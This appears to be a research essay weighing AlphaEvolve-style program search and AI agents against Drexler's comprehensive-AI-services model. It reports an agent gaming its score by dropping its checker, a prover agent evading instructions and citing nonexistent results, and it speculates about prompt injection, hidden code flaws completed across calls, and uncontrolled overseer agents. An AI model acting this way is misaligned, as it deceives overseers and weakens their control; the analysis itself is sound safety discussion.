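| Compressing a language model | Researchers' unfinished design | Similar size, 14.2% worse on a measure of accuracy | 12 hours, $20 |
| Coordinating several AI agents | Starting program | 47% of tasks completed, against 40% | 2 hours, $15 |

The table shows a range where Cheng and colleagues give different figures in different places. The costs exclude the researchers' work on the prompt and evaluator, which usually took a few hours to a few days.

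How much faster an evolved program is depends on which program it is compared with. For example, some large language models are divided into many "experts", and a program has to spread the busy ones evenly across processors. The open-source program from which the search began took about 540 milliseconds. A private version from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds, and the evolved version took 3.7. The evolved program was about 146 times as fast as the starting point but only about five times as fast as the best human version. Much of the larger gain came from replacing a slow loop, which the company's engineers had already done.

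The gap between the two comparisons was wider on the problem of sending data between clouds. The evolved program cut costs by 31.1% compared with a starting program that sent a separate copy to every destination. It saved nothing compared with the best published design, because the search had arrived at the same strategy.

A general language model's training data may also include the design it is being compared with. For databases that must order transactions as they arrive, OpenEvolve started with random ordering and ended with the best published method. Cheng and colleagues, some of whom invented that method, thought their paper was probably in the model's training data. They were less worried about this when transactions could be ordered in advance, because they knew of no published solution for that setting. The company's private code for balancing work was also unlikely to have been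 in the training data, yet the search found the same zigzag pattern for distributing the experts and improved on it.

Many searches failed. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures in 420 records. About a third were programs that would not run or that used up their budget, and roughly half were searches that stalled, for example by producing near-copies of the same program. In most of the rest, the final program ran but was flawed or no better than before. The evolved method for compressing a language model only adjusted the settings of the researchers' design. A twelfth project tried to adapt a caching program to graphics processors, but the program still failed some correctness tests after 120 rounds. In the test with several AI agents, one version scored well by dropping the agent that checked the others' work, but its success rate on real tasks fell to 30%.

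Cheng and colleagues expect the method to work well on small, self-contained pieces of code that take few resources to test, and poorly on changes that spread across a large system. They also expect it to be less effective on problems that existing solvers can handle directly. One example is integer linear programming, which covers many planning problems with whole-number answers and already has mature software. Specialist tools are likely to remain the better choice for such problems.

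### Repeating the tests

The Berkeley group ran a more systematic study two months later, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It tested three open-source search systems with two language models on ten problems, and repeated each search three times. The best combination of search system and model had a better average result than the human design on eight of the ten problems. The human designs did better at sending data between clouds, where the best combination cost about 10% more, and at coordinating AI agents. The load-balancing program became faster still, running in 1.51 milliseconds.

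The repeated searches also show that a single good result can make the method look better than it usually is. In the first study, OpenEvolve beat the published human design for interruptible cloud machines by 7%. In the second, its average was worse than that design's with either language model, and only one of the three search systems, GEPA, did better than the human design. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the first search ran for 400 rounds and the later ones for 100. Even so, a client who runs a search once should not expect to get the headline result.

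Much the same team did both studies, so the second is not an independent replication. *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026) provides some separate evidence. An extended version of OpenEvolve made seven heavily used functions in a large company's Java software an average of 15.22 times faster. The speedup was measured against the company's existing code, which may never have been carefully tuned, so it is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a specialist system or an expert who set out to speed up the same functions.

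### Google's results from May 2026

In an announcement in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported results from AlphaEvolve's first year of wider use. Google published all the figures, though some came from work with customers:

- *Power grids.* The task was to plan how much electricity each generator should produce without breaking the physical limits of the network. AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a Google neural network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%.
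- *DNA sequencing.* AlphaEvolve improved DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects sequencing errors, and reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- *Delivery routes.* The company FM Logistic found routes that were 10.4% more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.
- *Quantum computing.* AlphaEvolve suggested circuits for molecular simulations with a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones.
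- *Advertising.* The marketing company WPP made its models 10% more accurate than its own manual optimisation had.
- *Chemistry.* The software company Schrödinger made its machine-learning models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast, both to train and to use.

For delivery routes and advertising, the service was compared with work that people had already tuned. The same is true for quantum circuits if the conventional optimisation was thorough. These results are good evidence that the service has commercial value, but the announcement does not describe the older solutions in enough detail for an outsider to judge how strong they were. For Schrödinger's gain, the only baseline it gives is the company's earlier speed.

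Two of the companies supported the claims. Aaron Wenger, a senior director at the sequencing company PacBio, said that the DNA improvement made its instruments meaningfully more accurate, and Gabriel Marques of Schrödinger said that faster models would shorten research and development. Both statements come from satisfied users and are not independent tests.

The power-grid figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The original network found a workable plan in only 14% of cases, so much of the gain may be due to the weak baseline. Google also did not say how the improved network compares with the conventional numerical solvers engineers have for this problem. It said the improvement greatly reduces the need for costly further processing of the network's answers.

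In the power-grid and DNA results, AlphaEvolve improved a specialist AI system rather than outperforming it, and the specialist still does the work. A laboratory can use the improved version of DeepConsensus to correct DNA sequences without running a general language model. As in Drexler's model, a development service produces a narrow product, but here the developer is a general system that can also write scheduling rules and plan delivery routes. Narrow systems can therefore remain competitive as products even where a general system has taken over much of their design.

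## Does it hold its own against autonomous agents?

A client with a hard optimisation problem could use an autonomous agent instead of a fixed search loop, giving the same language model a computer and letting it decide what to read, what to try and when to stop. If agents regularly got better results this way, AlphaEvolve would look less competitive. Whether this would also weaken Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services depends on why he thought people could do without AGI agents.

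### Why Drexler saw little value in AGI agents

In section 12 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argued that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Together with the neighbouring sections it relies on, the argument runs as follows:

1. People value an AI system for the work it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. They care about the scope, quality and reliability of that work, and about the time, money and effort it takes to get it.
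2. No single job needs every ability. Meeting the demand for new kinds of work needs a general capacity to add abilities as people ask for them.
3. Adding an ability is engineering. Someone has to define the function, design and test a system, put it to use and upgrade it, and AI can take over more and more of these tasks.
4. An AI that could improve itself would first have to be good at building AI systems. Developers could use that skill to build services before any such AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.
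5. Packing the whole process into one self-modifying agent would make it harder to build and harder to inspect, and would not produce anything more useful.

Some people would want AGI agents anyway, but Drexler thought the stronger motives, such as military and economic competition, require only that the work gets done.

Most of this is hard to dispute. The controversial claim is that a single agent would produce nothing more useful, and Drexler made this partly true by definition. His model counts coordinating other services behind a single interface as a service. He therefore wrote that anyone who expects an AGI agent to offer something further has either misunderstood the model or thinks it can't work. By that definition, an agent can't cover a wider range of tasks than the services do. It could still do them better, faster, more reliably, more cheaply or with less human effort, which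 are the measures Drexler proposed.

He expected separate components to be more reliable. Developers can test each one alone, reuse those that work, and have independent systems look for faults in each other's proposals. AlphaEvolve has a simple version of this, because the program that evaluates a candidate is separate from the model that wrote it.

### Objections from Gwern and Ngo

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against relying on "tool AIs", which only provide information and leave people to act on it. The economic part of the argument is that when one step in a process accounts for half the delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed. A trading firm whose staff approve each trade will therefore lose to one whose staff don't. Gwern also points to chess, where human players working with computers once chose most of the moves.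 As the programs improved, the humans in many games mainly added mistakes.

People work before and after an AlphaEvolve run, but they don't have to approve individual candidates, which is where they would slow it down most. In the Berkeley tests, preparing the prompt and evaluator usually took a few hours to a few days, while the searches took between 40 minutes and 12 hours. If preparation takes 16 hours and the search takes four, an instant search would shorten the job by only a fifth. Automating the preparation could save more time. An autonomous agent can attempt that, but AlphaEvolve's loop needs an evaluator before it can start.

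Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to use outside software. Similarly, researchers who analyse a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the tests that a fixed plan would require. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from exploring.

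By the same reasoning, an agent could run AlphaEvolve's loop unchanged and depart from it only when it sees something better. In practice, the agent has to use some of its resources to decide what to do, and it may depart from the loop at the wrong moment. The proof doesn't account for these problems, so only experiments can show whether the freedom helps overall. Gwern's argument is also stronger against people who would confine AI to giving advice than against Drexler, who expected services to include agents.

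In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo directly critiqued Drexler's model, which the two had discussed several times. He found it plausible that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

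Ngo doubted that complex work divides neatly into parts. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments. A unified system might have parts too, but it could learn how to divide the work among them. Ngo expected a learned division to work better than any that people had to specify or even understand, because training a whole system at once was already outperforming designs assembled by hand. He added that if many services need the same mental abilities, it is more efficient to have one system with those abilities, especially if it can pick up new tasks without retraining.

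AlphaEvolve partly supports Ngo's argument. One general model writes the programs in every field, and it can start on a new problem from a prompt without retraining. But people still specify how AlphaEvolve's parts fit together, and it has produced competitive results anyway on problems where a score captures what the client wants. Ngo's own example is different because nobody has a reliable formula for scoring how well an essay conveys an idea.

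### What present-day agents can show

The agents people can test today differ from the AGI agents these writers were arguing about. Drexler wrote that even agents that are "artificial, intelligent, and general" fit his model when people supply them as services, so a coding agent could outperform AlphaEvolve without refuting him.

The comparison can still show how much a system gains from choosing its own next step, a freedom an AGI agent would have to a much greater degree. If results keep improving as developers give systems more of this freedom, developers have a reason to continue, and the pressure Gwern describes is real. If a fixed procedure does equally well with the same model and budget, that pressure is weak, at least for problems of the same kind.

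### One model, several procedures

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it once. In *CodeEvolve*, Ajay Krishna Borra and colleagues at the software company Salesforce compared this with an evolutionary search on the seven heavily used Java functions mentioned earlier. The search's version was faster for five functions and slightly slower for the other two, which needed only a well-known substitution. The average speedup was 15.22 times for the search and 7.12 times for the single attempt.

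One function accounts for most of that difference. It compared two collections item by item, and storing one of them for quick lookup made it 90 times faster with the search and 42 times faster with the single attempt. Across the other six functions, the average speedup was 2.7 times with the search and 1.3 times with the single attempt. The single attempt also made one function slower than before. The two methods had unequal budgets, and the single attempt used Claude 4 Sonnet, while the search figures are averages across four other models. The results suggest that searching helps, but they can't show how much of the gain comes from having more attempts.

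In a separate test on programs in Apex, Salesforce's own language, Borra and colleagues compared the basic search system with an improved one. Among other changes, the improved system had a language model read the error messages and repair a failing program before it could enter the database. The changes made the search much more dependable, raising the number of programs that passed all their tests from about 8 to 19.5 out of 20 per search. The best program's score rose only from 0.942 to 0.950.

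*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two very simple procedures with established search systems, giving each method the same budget. The first, repeated sampling, asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second, sampling in rounds, asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Neither procedure favours the higher-scoring programs during the search.

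| Problems | Limit for each method | Established system | Repeated sampling matched or beat it on | Sampling in rounds matched or beat it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 | 6 |
| 10 difficult optimisation tasks | 50 programs per task | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |

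ShinkaEvolve is an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE is a search system designed for this type of competition. On the mathematical problems, all the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same instructions. The simple procedures took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because independent samples are easy to generate in parallel. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so luck may explain some of the individual results. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to luck because it recurs under three kinds of limit.

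The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published results because the system is closed-source. Those results were better than those of sampling in rounds on five of the nine mathematical problems and equal or worse on the other four. The widest gap was on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres and both simple procedures reached only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the gap doesn't measure how much its search loop contributed.

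How people set up the problem mattered more than the search procedure. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods reduced it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. In a test of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three without it.

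These results weaken the case for AlphaEvolve's complex machinery more than the case for services. Repeated sampling is an even more limited service than AlphaEvolve, because each attempt starts from scratch. But the results also suggest a possible advantage for agents. A fixed loop has to accept the problem as the client wrote it. An agent that could recognise and replace a poor formulation might gain more than any improvement to the loop would, though the client would then have to check that the agent had solved the right problem.

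None of these tests included a general autonomous agent. Gideoni and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on the machine-learning competitions, in which the benchmark's creators found that AIDE, a search procedure, did better than OpenHands, a platform for general software agents. But that comparison dates from 2024, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

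### AlphaProof Nexus

A more recent comparison comes from mathematics. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's framework for agents that prove theorems. *Science* published a study of it in October, according to SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026). The agents write in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every logical step. As with AlphaEvolve, the client supplies a file and marks the parts that may change. The file states the theorem and has a placeholder for the proof.

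The basic version runs several copies of an agent independently. Each copy reasons about the problem, edits the proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a session ends without a proof, the agent adds a note on what it has learned to the file that the next session starts from.

The full version lets the agents send parts of a proof to AlphaProof, a specialist system that DeepMind trained to prove theorems at the level of the mathematical olympiad. It also gives them a shared database of partial proofs, an idea taken from AlphaEvolve. A proof either passes or fails, so there is no intermediate score to guide the search. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore had a cheaper language model compare partial proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. They turned the results into chess-style ratings and used these to decide which attempts the agents should build on.

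The full version tried 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Aarhus University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the system ran for hours or days without human help.

Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine solved Erdős problems to the basic version, which solved all of them but cost more on the harder ones. They see this as part of a shift from specially trained systems to "simple agentic loops" as language models improve.

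The researchers chose the nine problems after the full version had solved them, which favored that version, but the basic version solved them too. The test can't show whether the basic version would have solved any of the other 344. AlphaEvolve itself wasn't in the test, although Gideoni and colleagues cite the result as support for their own and describe it as a simple method competing with AlphaEvolve. All the versions used agents that reason over many steps and respond to errors, and the comparison measured what a specialist prover and an evolutionary database add to them. On these nine problems, the additions made the hard cases cheaper to solve but weren't necessary.

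The agents' failures also bear on Drexler's preference for separate components. In a sample of unsolved problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that slightly reworded the theorem. It kept doing so after they told it not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent results that it claimed were in the mathematical literature. Lean accepted none of these as finished proofs. The agent was free to choose its steps, but its results were trustworthy only because a separate program checked them.

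### Large teams of agents

OpenAI used agents on a far larger scale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its proof, published in September 2026 and checked by computer, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (September 2026), in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, reported that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they spent about a century of agent time. Pablo Haya Coll, a language-technology researcher in Madrid, wrote for SMC España that the agents worked together and used models specialised in mathematics.

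The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute makes it hard to know how much of the main idea came from the agents. The result still shows that agents can carry out a very difficult proof, but a search loop might also have succeeded with the same models and the same century of computing.

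The problem also did not require an AGI agent in Drexler's sense. People had posed the question, and the agents' task would end with a proof that a computer could check. Their resources were enormous but finite. OpenAI's result adds to the case for agents by suggesting that freedom to choose steps is useful at the highest level of mathematics, where a promising idea may take a long time to produce anything a program could score.

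Google has also turned to teams of agents. *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* (Vahab Mirrokni, Google Research, November 2026) presents results from a feature of Antigravity, Google's platform for software agents. The teams worked with human experts on open problems in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering. Google had earlier reported gains from AlphaEvolve in several of these fields, including an improvement to its data-centre scheduler, so the two approaches now overlap.

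In summarizing the results, Mirrokni credits the agent teams and the experts and doesn't mention AlphaEvolve. The agents may have taken over work that AlphaEvolve used to do, called AlphaEvolve as a tool, or had no use for it on these problems. The summary is consistent with all three, so it isn't evidence that agents have replaced AlphaEvolve.

### Replacement or client

The spread of agents could mean that they are displacing the fixed loop, because a strong enough model can organise its own search. It could also mean that they are starting to use the loop as a service, which Drexler's model allows.

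The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus is the best evidence that autonomous agents could displace evolutionary search. It solved the same nine problems with no shared database and no method for choosing among earlier attempts. Theorem proving may suit agents, though, because they can use Lean's error messages to work out what to fix, while a pass-or-fail result gives an evolutionary search little to work with. In problems such as packing circles or speeding up a sorting function, each candidate gets a numerical score, small improvements add up, and a cheap procedure can try hundreds of programs without planning each step. The sampling results suggest that a simple fixed procedure is still good value on such problems.

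In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, an agent acts as the client of a specialist system, AlphaProof, and decides which bounded jobs to give it. On a problem about sums of numbers with restricted digits, the agent split the proof into four parts and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved three. The agent then broke the fourth into simpler statements and sent those, and AlphaProof completed the proof.

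AlphaEvolve has also supported an agent's work. Tsoukalas and colleagues, studying whether a graph can be reconstructed from its parts, used AlphaEvolve experiments to help formulate two new conjectures, and their agent proved one of them. The researchers carried the results from one system to the other themselves. Google's package for operating AlphaEvolve from a coding agent would let the agent do this.

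Some systems fit neither reading because they combine the two, putting agents inside the loop. In the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, agents replace the proposer, and each may reason and use tools for many steps before adding an attempt to the database. *Arbor* (2026) describes an agent system that optimises computer systems by searching a tree of scored candidates. Earlier systems mostly improved one layer of software and tested only that layer. Arbor tests every change on the whole system, because a routine that is faster in isolation can slow everything down by using resources that other parts need.

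The evidence therefore favors combining agents with evolutionary search over replacing it with them, except perhaps in theorem proving. It doesn't support the idea that useful systems need open-ended goals or have to rewrite themselves. Where sources describe how the agents worked, the gains came from choosing steps, responding to errors and using tools, all of which Drexler's agent services could do.

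Having agents as clients raises one of Ngo's objections again. He expected that combining many services to do arbitrary tasks would require an "overseer" service with a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods. Even if every service under it were safe, an overseer with its own goals could use those services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too, and thought their real disagreement was over whether such an overseer could compete.

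AlphaProof Nexus avoids most of this problem because its agent oversees so little. A mathematician chooses the theorem, a validator checks that the agent hasn't tampered with the statement, and in the Erdős tests the search ended after 3,000 sessions if it had found no proof. A coding agent that chose its own problems and ordered AlphaEvolve runs month after month would be much closer to the overseer Ngo described, even though each run would stop on time.

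## Does a general model inside the loop break the promise of limits?

A budget makes an AlphaEvolve run stop on time, but it doesn't limit what the proposer knows or can do. The proposer is Gemini, a general model that can also translate a novel or plan a trip. Drexler expected competition to remove such extra abilities from services without anyone having to forbid them.

### Why Drexler expected narrow systems

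Drexler based this prediction on cost. In section 8.3 of his report, he compared AI systems to vehicles. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because engineers who optimize a design for one purpose have to sacrifice others. Each ability of a neural network likewise takes up capacity, training time and computing power, so a developer who wants the best translator for the least money won't pay for route planning as well.

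Drexler argued that, contrary to a common assumption, stronger optimisation for a bounded task makes an AI system less dangerous, because it leaves less room for anything else. Well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Working out a harmful plan also takes knowledge and computing that an efficient design would have left out. This would therefore protect even against dangers that nobody had thought of.

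In section 9.3 he added that people don't need to understand how a system's network works to know roughly what the system can't do. The limits are imprecise because a system can infer things that its developers never gave it, but it can't infer everything. For example, nobody could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. Skills far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, "will be reliably absent".

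Narrow skills would also make a large system easier to monitor, because it would have to call on other services for whatever it couldn't do itself. Drexler imagined a system that organises food production. Requests for help with cooking and delivery would be normal, but a request for help making a neurotoxin would be a warning sign. If one general model does all the work inside a single network, there are no such requests to monitor.

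The prediction holds for the programs that AlphaEvolve produces. The formula it found for Google's data centres can only rank machines for incoming jobs. But the prediction fails for the proposer. Packing circles into a square doesn't require knowing French, yet competition has not produced a proposer without that knowledge. AlphaEvolve did significantly worse on matrix multiplication when it used only a small language model, so the pressure for good results favoured a more capable general model over a smaller one.

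### Paying for training once

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote that the report had given him the impression, which Drexler may not have intended, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, using as little computing as the task required. That might make sense when training is cheap, as it mostly was in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when a model needs something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to become good enough. Barnett thought the report had missed that developers can instead train one "foundation model" on broad data and then adapt it to each task for a small extra cost.

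Barnett illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Suppose also that a general model costs $999 billion to create, and $1 billion to adapt to each task. For a single task the two approaches cost the same. For ten tasks, separate systems cost $10 trillion and the shared model costs $1.009 trillion. More generally, let *G* be the cost of the general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *s* the cost of a separate system. For *n* tasks, the shared model is cheaper when

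*G* + *na* < *ns*

With a shared model, someone has already paid for abilities that the task doesn't need, and removing them costs extra. This reverses Drexler's argument, which assumed that a developer saves money by leaving those abilities out.

Running costs, however, favour narrow models, since a large general model usually costs more to use than a small one. Barnett expected developers to compress their adapted models for this reason, at least for jobs such as translation that need less breadth than a chief executive's. Drexler's pressure towards narrowness therefore still applies where a service does the same job a vast number of times. Most searches for programs don't involve that much repetition. None of the Berkeley searches cost more than $20 in model fees, so a narrow proposer built for one of those problems could have saved at most that much on the search.

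Drexler already had much of this reasoning in 2019. He noted that a maker of self-driving cars can spread the cost of training over its whole fleet. He also described a Google translation network that handled 12 language pairs, used no more parameters than the network for a single pair, and performed nearly as well as the best single-pair systems. But he applied this reasoning to systems with similar tasks. Researchers had found it hard to carry learning over even from one video game to another, so he saw no compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system for both witty conversation and skilful driving. Barnett thought this view forgivable because the report came out only months after researchers had popularised adapting trained language models, and just before OpenAI published GPT-2.

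### Broad knowledge and a bounded task

Drexler's translation example, in section 21 of the report, offers a possible defence. He wrote the translator's task as *string → string*, programmers' notation for text in and text out, and the task stays the same however much the system knows. On this view, a general model is no more of a problem in AlphaEvolve than in a translation service.

In 2019 this was consistent with the prediction about absent skills, because Drexler distinguished between what a system knows and what it can do. A model that writes code weakens this distinction, because it can turn much of what it knows into a program that can act when a computer runs it. AlphaEvolve's proposer also takes in text and returns text, but the evaluator then runs the result.

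Drexler's translator keeps to translation because its developers trained it for nothing else. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which Google trained for many uses. During a run, Gemini keeps to one task mostly because of the prompt and the surrounding software, and the same model would do a different job with a different prompt.

AlphaEvolve therefore supports Drexler's conclusion that a system with broad knowledge can do a bounded job, but without the safeguard he expected. The services he predicted in sections 8 and 9 would be safe partly because they lacked the ability to do much harm. A general proposer may have that ability, so the client has to rely on the instructions given to the proposer and on software that limits what its programs can reach. This promise is weaker and takes work to keep, because the client has to run candidates in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that can contain anything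 a skilled programmer might write. A proposer that could only write matrix arithmetic would need much less containment.

Developers could deliberately restore the lost limit. Drexler noted that the costs used in optimisation need not be real prices, so a developer could penalise spare capacity heavily to shape a system. He also suggested extracting particular skills from a general system and putting them into a compact one that lacks the rest. Either method might produce a narrow proposer, but the extra training would cost money and the results might be worse. Drexler had considered it fortunate that the safe way to build AI was also the practical one, but this is no longer true of the proposer's knowledge and skills.

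### Drexler's later views

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section. He acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models are one general technology that can provide many different services. He thought this generality made specialisation easier, because developers can fit a general model to a role with further training and prompts. He judged the resulting model's focus on its role to be flawed but still bounded. He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them.

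His reassessment is less satisfactory on skills. He wrote only that current uses of language models were consistent with section 9, and he did not discuss its prediction that off-task skills would be absent. A reader raised a different objection, that an agent that could make money by any available means, with hardly any supervision, would be extremely valuable to its owner. General models strengthen this objection because a model used in a bounded search can also be used in such an agent.

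Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, based the case for safety more on motives than on missing abilities. An animal that dies leaves no further descendants, so evolution has tied all of animals' abilities to survival and reproduction. AI developers instead keep the parameters, network designs and training methods that do well on useful tasks, and a system's own survival isn't part of the test. Drexler concluded that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and have no built-in drive to do more.

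The essay also changes what is limited. In 2019 Drexler had presented limits on capability as one of the main benefits of optimisation. The essay instead describes organisations in which some AI systems suggest plans, people choose among them, and other AI systems carry out tasks within scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". Drexler added that a smarter system is better in every role. AlphaEvolve fits this later view much better than the 2019 one.

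Drexler recognised that models can still behave as if they had aims. They learn from the writing of people who value their own survival and seek power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Some training and system designs can also produce goal-directed behaviour. He called this "contingent agency" and expected developers to be able to correct it, because the system as a whole would not be organised around it.

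In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, which is more careful than the old title, he accepts that AI systems can and do show goal-directed behaviour, and claims only that survival drives don't arise by default. He also argues that the burden of proof is unequal, because anyone who thinks that all sufficiently capable AI will be dangerous has to defend a universal claim, while he needs only one kind of design that avoids the danger. The logic is correct, but it gives limited help to a client, who needs to know about the particular model in use, including any harmful habits it picked up from its training data.

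Other writers disagree about how far a system's ability can be separated from its motives. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that systems able to complete long tasks will tend to behave as though they want things. He accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software supplies them. AlphaEvolve fits both parts of this view, because each call to the proposer is a short task, while the loop works to raise one score over thousands of calls. If long tasks do require something like wanting, AlphaEvolve has it in ordinary code that the client can stop.

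The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes Drexler's side in *What Does AI Want?*. He distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow targets people give machines, and observes that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. That is true but not very reassuring about a search loop, which keeps prompting the proposer until the budget runs out.

*The Selfish Machine* answers a related worry from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that natural selection among AI systems would give them drives for self-preservation and dominance. It replies that selection becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent designers direct it. A run of AlphaEvolve is an unusually clear case of directed selection, because the client chooses the score. Selection acts on the programs and leaves the proposing model's weights unchanged, so a run can't give the model a survival drive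 or remove a tendency it already has.

### What confines the proposer

During a run, several things restrict what the proposer can do. Most of them are outside the model.

| Limit | What it restricts | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Whether the model keeps to the job in the prompt | In the model |
| Gaps in the training data | What the model knows without help | In the model |
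| Prompt | The job, and what the model learns about the client | In the arrangement |
| No memory between calls | What one call can pass to the next, apart from text in the database | In the arrangement |
| Marked blocks | Which code an edit can change | In the arrangement |
| Evaluator | Which programs score well enough to influence later ones | In the arrangement |
| Sandbox | What a candidate program can reach when it runs | In the arrangement, on the client's machines |

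Training a model to follow instructions makes some behaviour unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The software around the model can set much firmer limits. If the software rejects every edit outside the marked blocks and has no bugs, the model can't get such an edit through, however intelligent it is. But a client can remove an important limit without changing Gemini, for example by giving candidate programs access to the internet.

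Drexler's original prediction holds up best in its claim that lack of information limits what a system can do. The proposer can't do a task that requires a fact it lacks, and it starts each call knowing only what the prompt says about the client. Drexler recommended giving systems information relevant to their task but not information about their general circumstances. AlphaEvolve allows this but doesn't enforce it, because clients can add whatever background material they like.

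Clients also have to define much of the task themselves. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematical research. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. Despite the proposer's broad knowledge, the experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

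A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* proposed that developers keep general models within limits by dividing work into small subtasks, clearing the model's input after each one, passing on as little information as possible, and leaving final control to code that people have written and checked. AlphaEvolve follows most of these rules, but it doesn't minimize the information it passes on, because each prompt contains earlier programs in full. Those programs can include comments and unused code, which the model will read even though they don't affect the score.

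### A proposer with no aims of its own

How well the arrangement works depends on whether the proposer has any aim beyond answering each call. If it has none, as Drexler believes is normal, it reads the prompt, writes an edit and stops. It may know how to attack a computer network, but a request to speed up a sorting function gives it no reason to use that knowledge. Its broad knowledge is then as harmless as the translator's, and losing the limit on skills makes little difference to its behavior.

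Some risks remain. The proposer can make mistakes, and a client can ask for something harmful. A model without lasting aims may also adopt whatever aims its prompt suggests, so hostile instructions in a document the client pastes in could redirect it for that call. The loop as a whole searches hard for a high score even if no single call does. A program that has gone through 15 edits can have properties that none of the 15 calls was meant to produce. But these are problems with the client's instructions, the text in the prompts and the measure of success, all of which people can examine without understanding the inside of the model.

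### A proposer with a persistent tendency

The lack of memory between calls is much less useful if the model has an unwanted tendency in its weights, such as occasionally writing code with a security hole that opens only for one unusual input. Without memory, the model can't privately carry information from one call to the next, but it can still repeat the tendency because every call uses the same weights.

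In section 20 of his report, Drexler wrote that a series of "history-blind, single-move decisions" makes it harder for AI systems to cooperate in deceiving people, while similarity among the systems makes it easier. AlphaEvolve has both. Each call starts with no memory of previous ones, but the calls may all go to one model, and they can all include code that earlier calls left in the database. One call could write half of a hidden flaw, and a later call with the same tendency could recognise and complete it. A client could still read the code, which is a real advantage over an opaque system, but might miss a small flaw in a long program.

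Whether such a flaw reaches the client depends on how it affects the score. Programs with the flaw will tend to lose to programs without it if the flaw makes them fail a test, or if it makes them slower and the evaluator measures speed. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, and reports that only correct, top-ranked programs go back into the database. Such a filter is good at removing ordinary mistakes, as long as the tests cover them.

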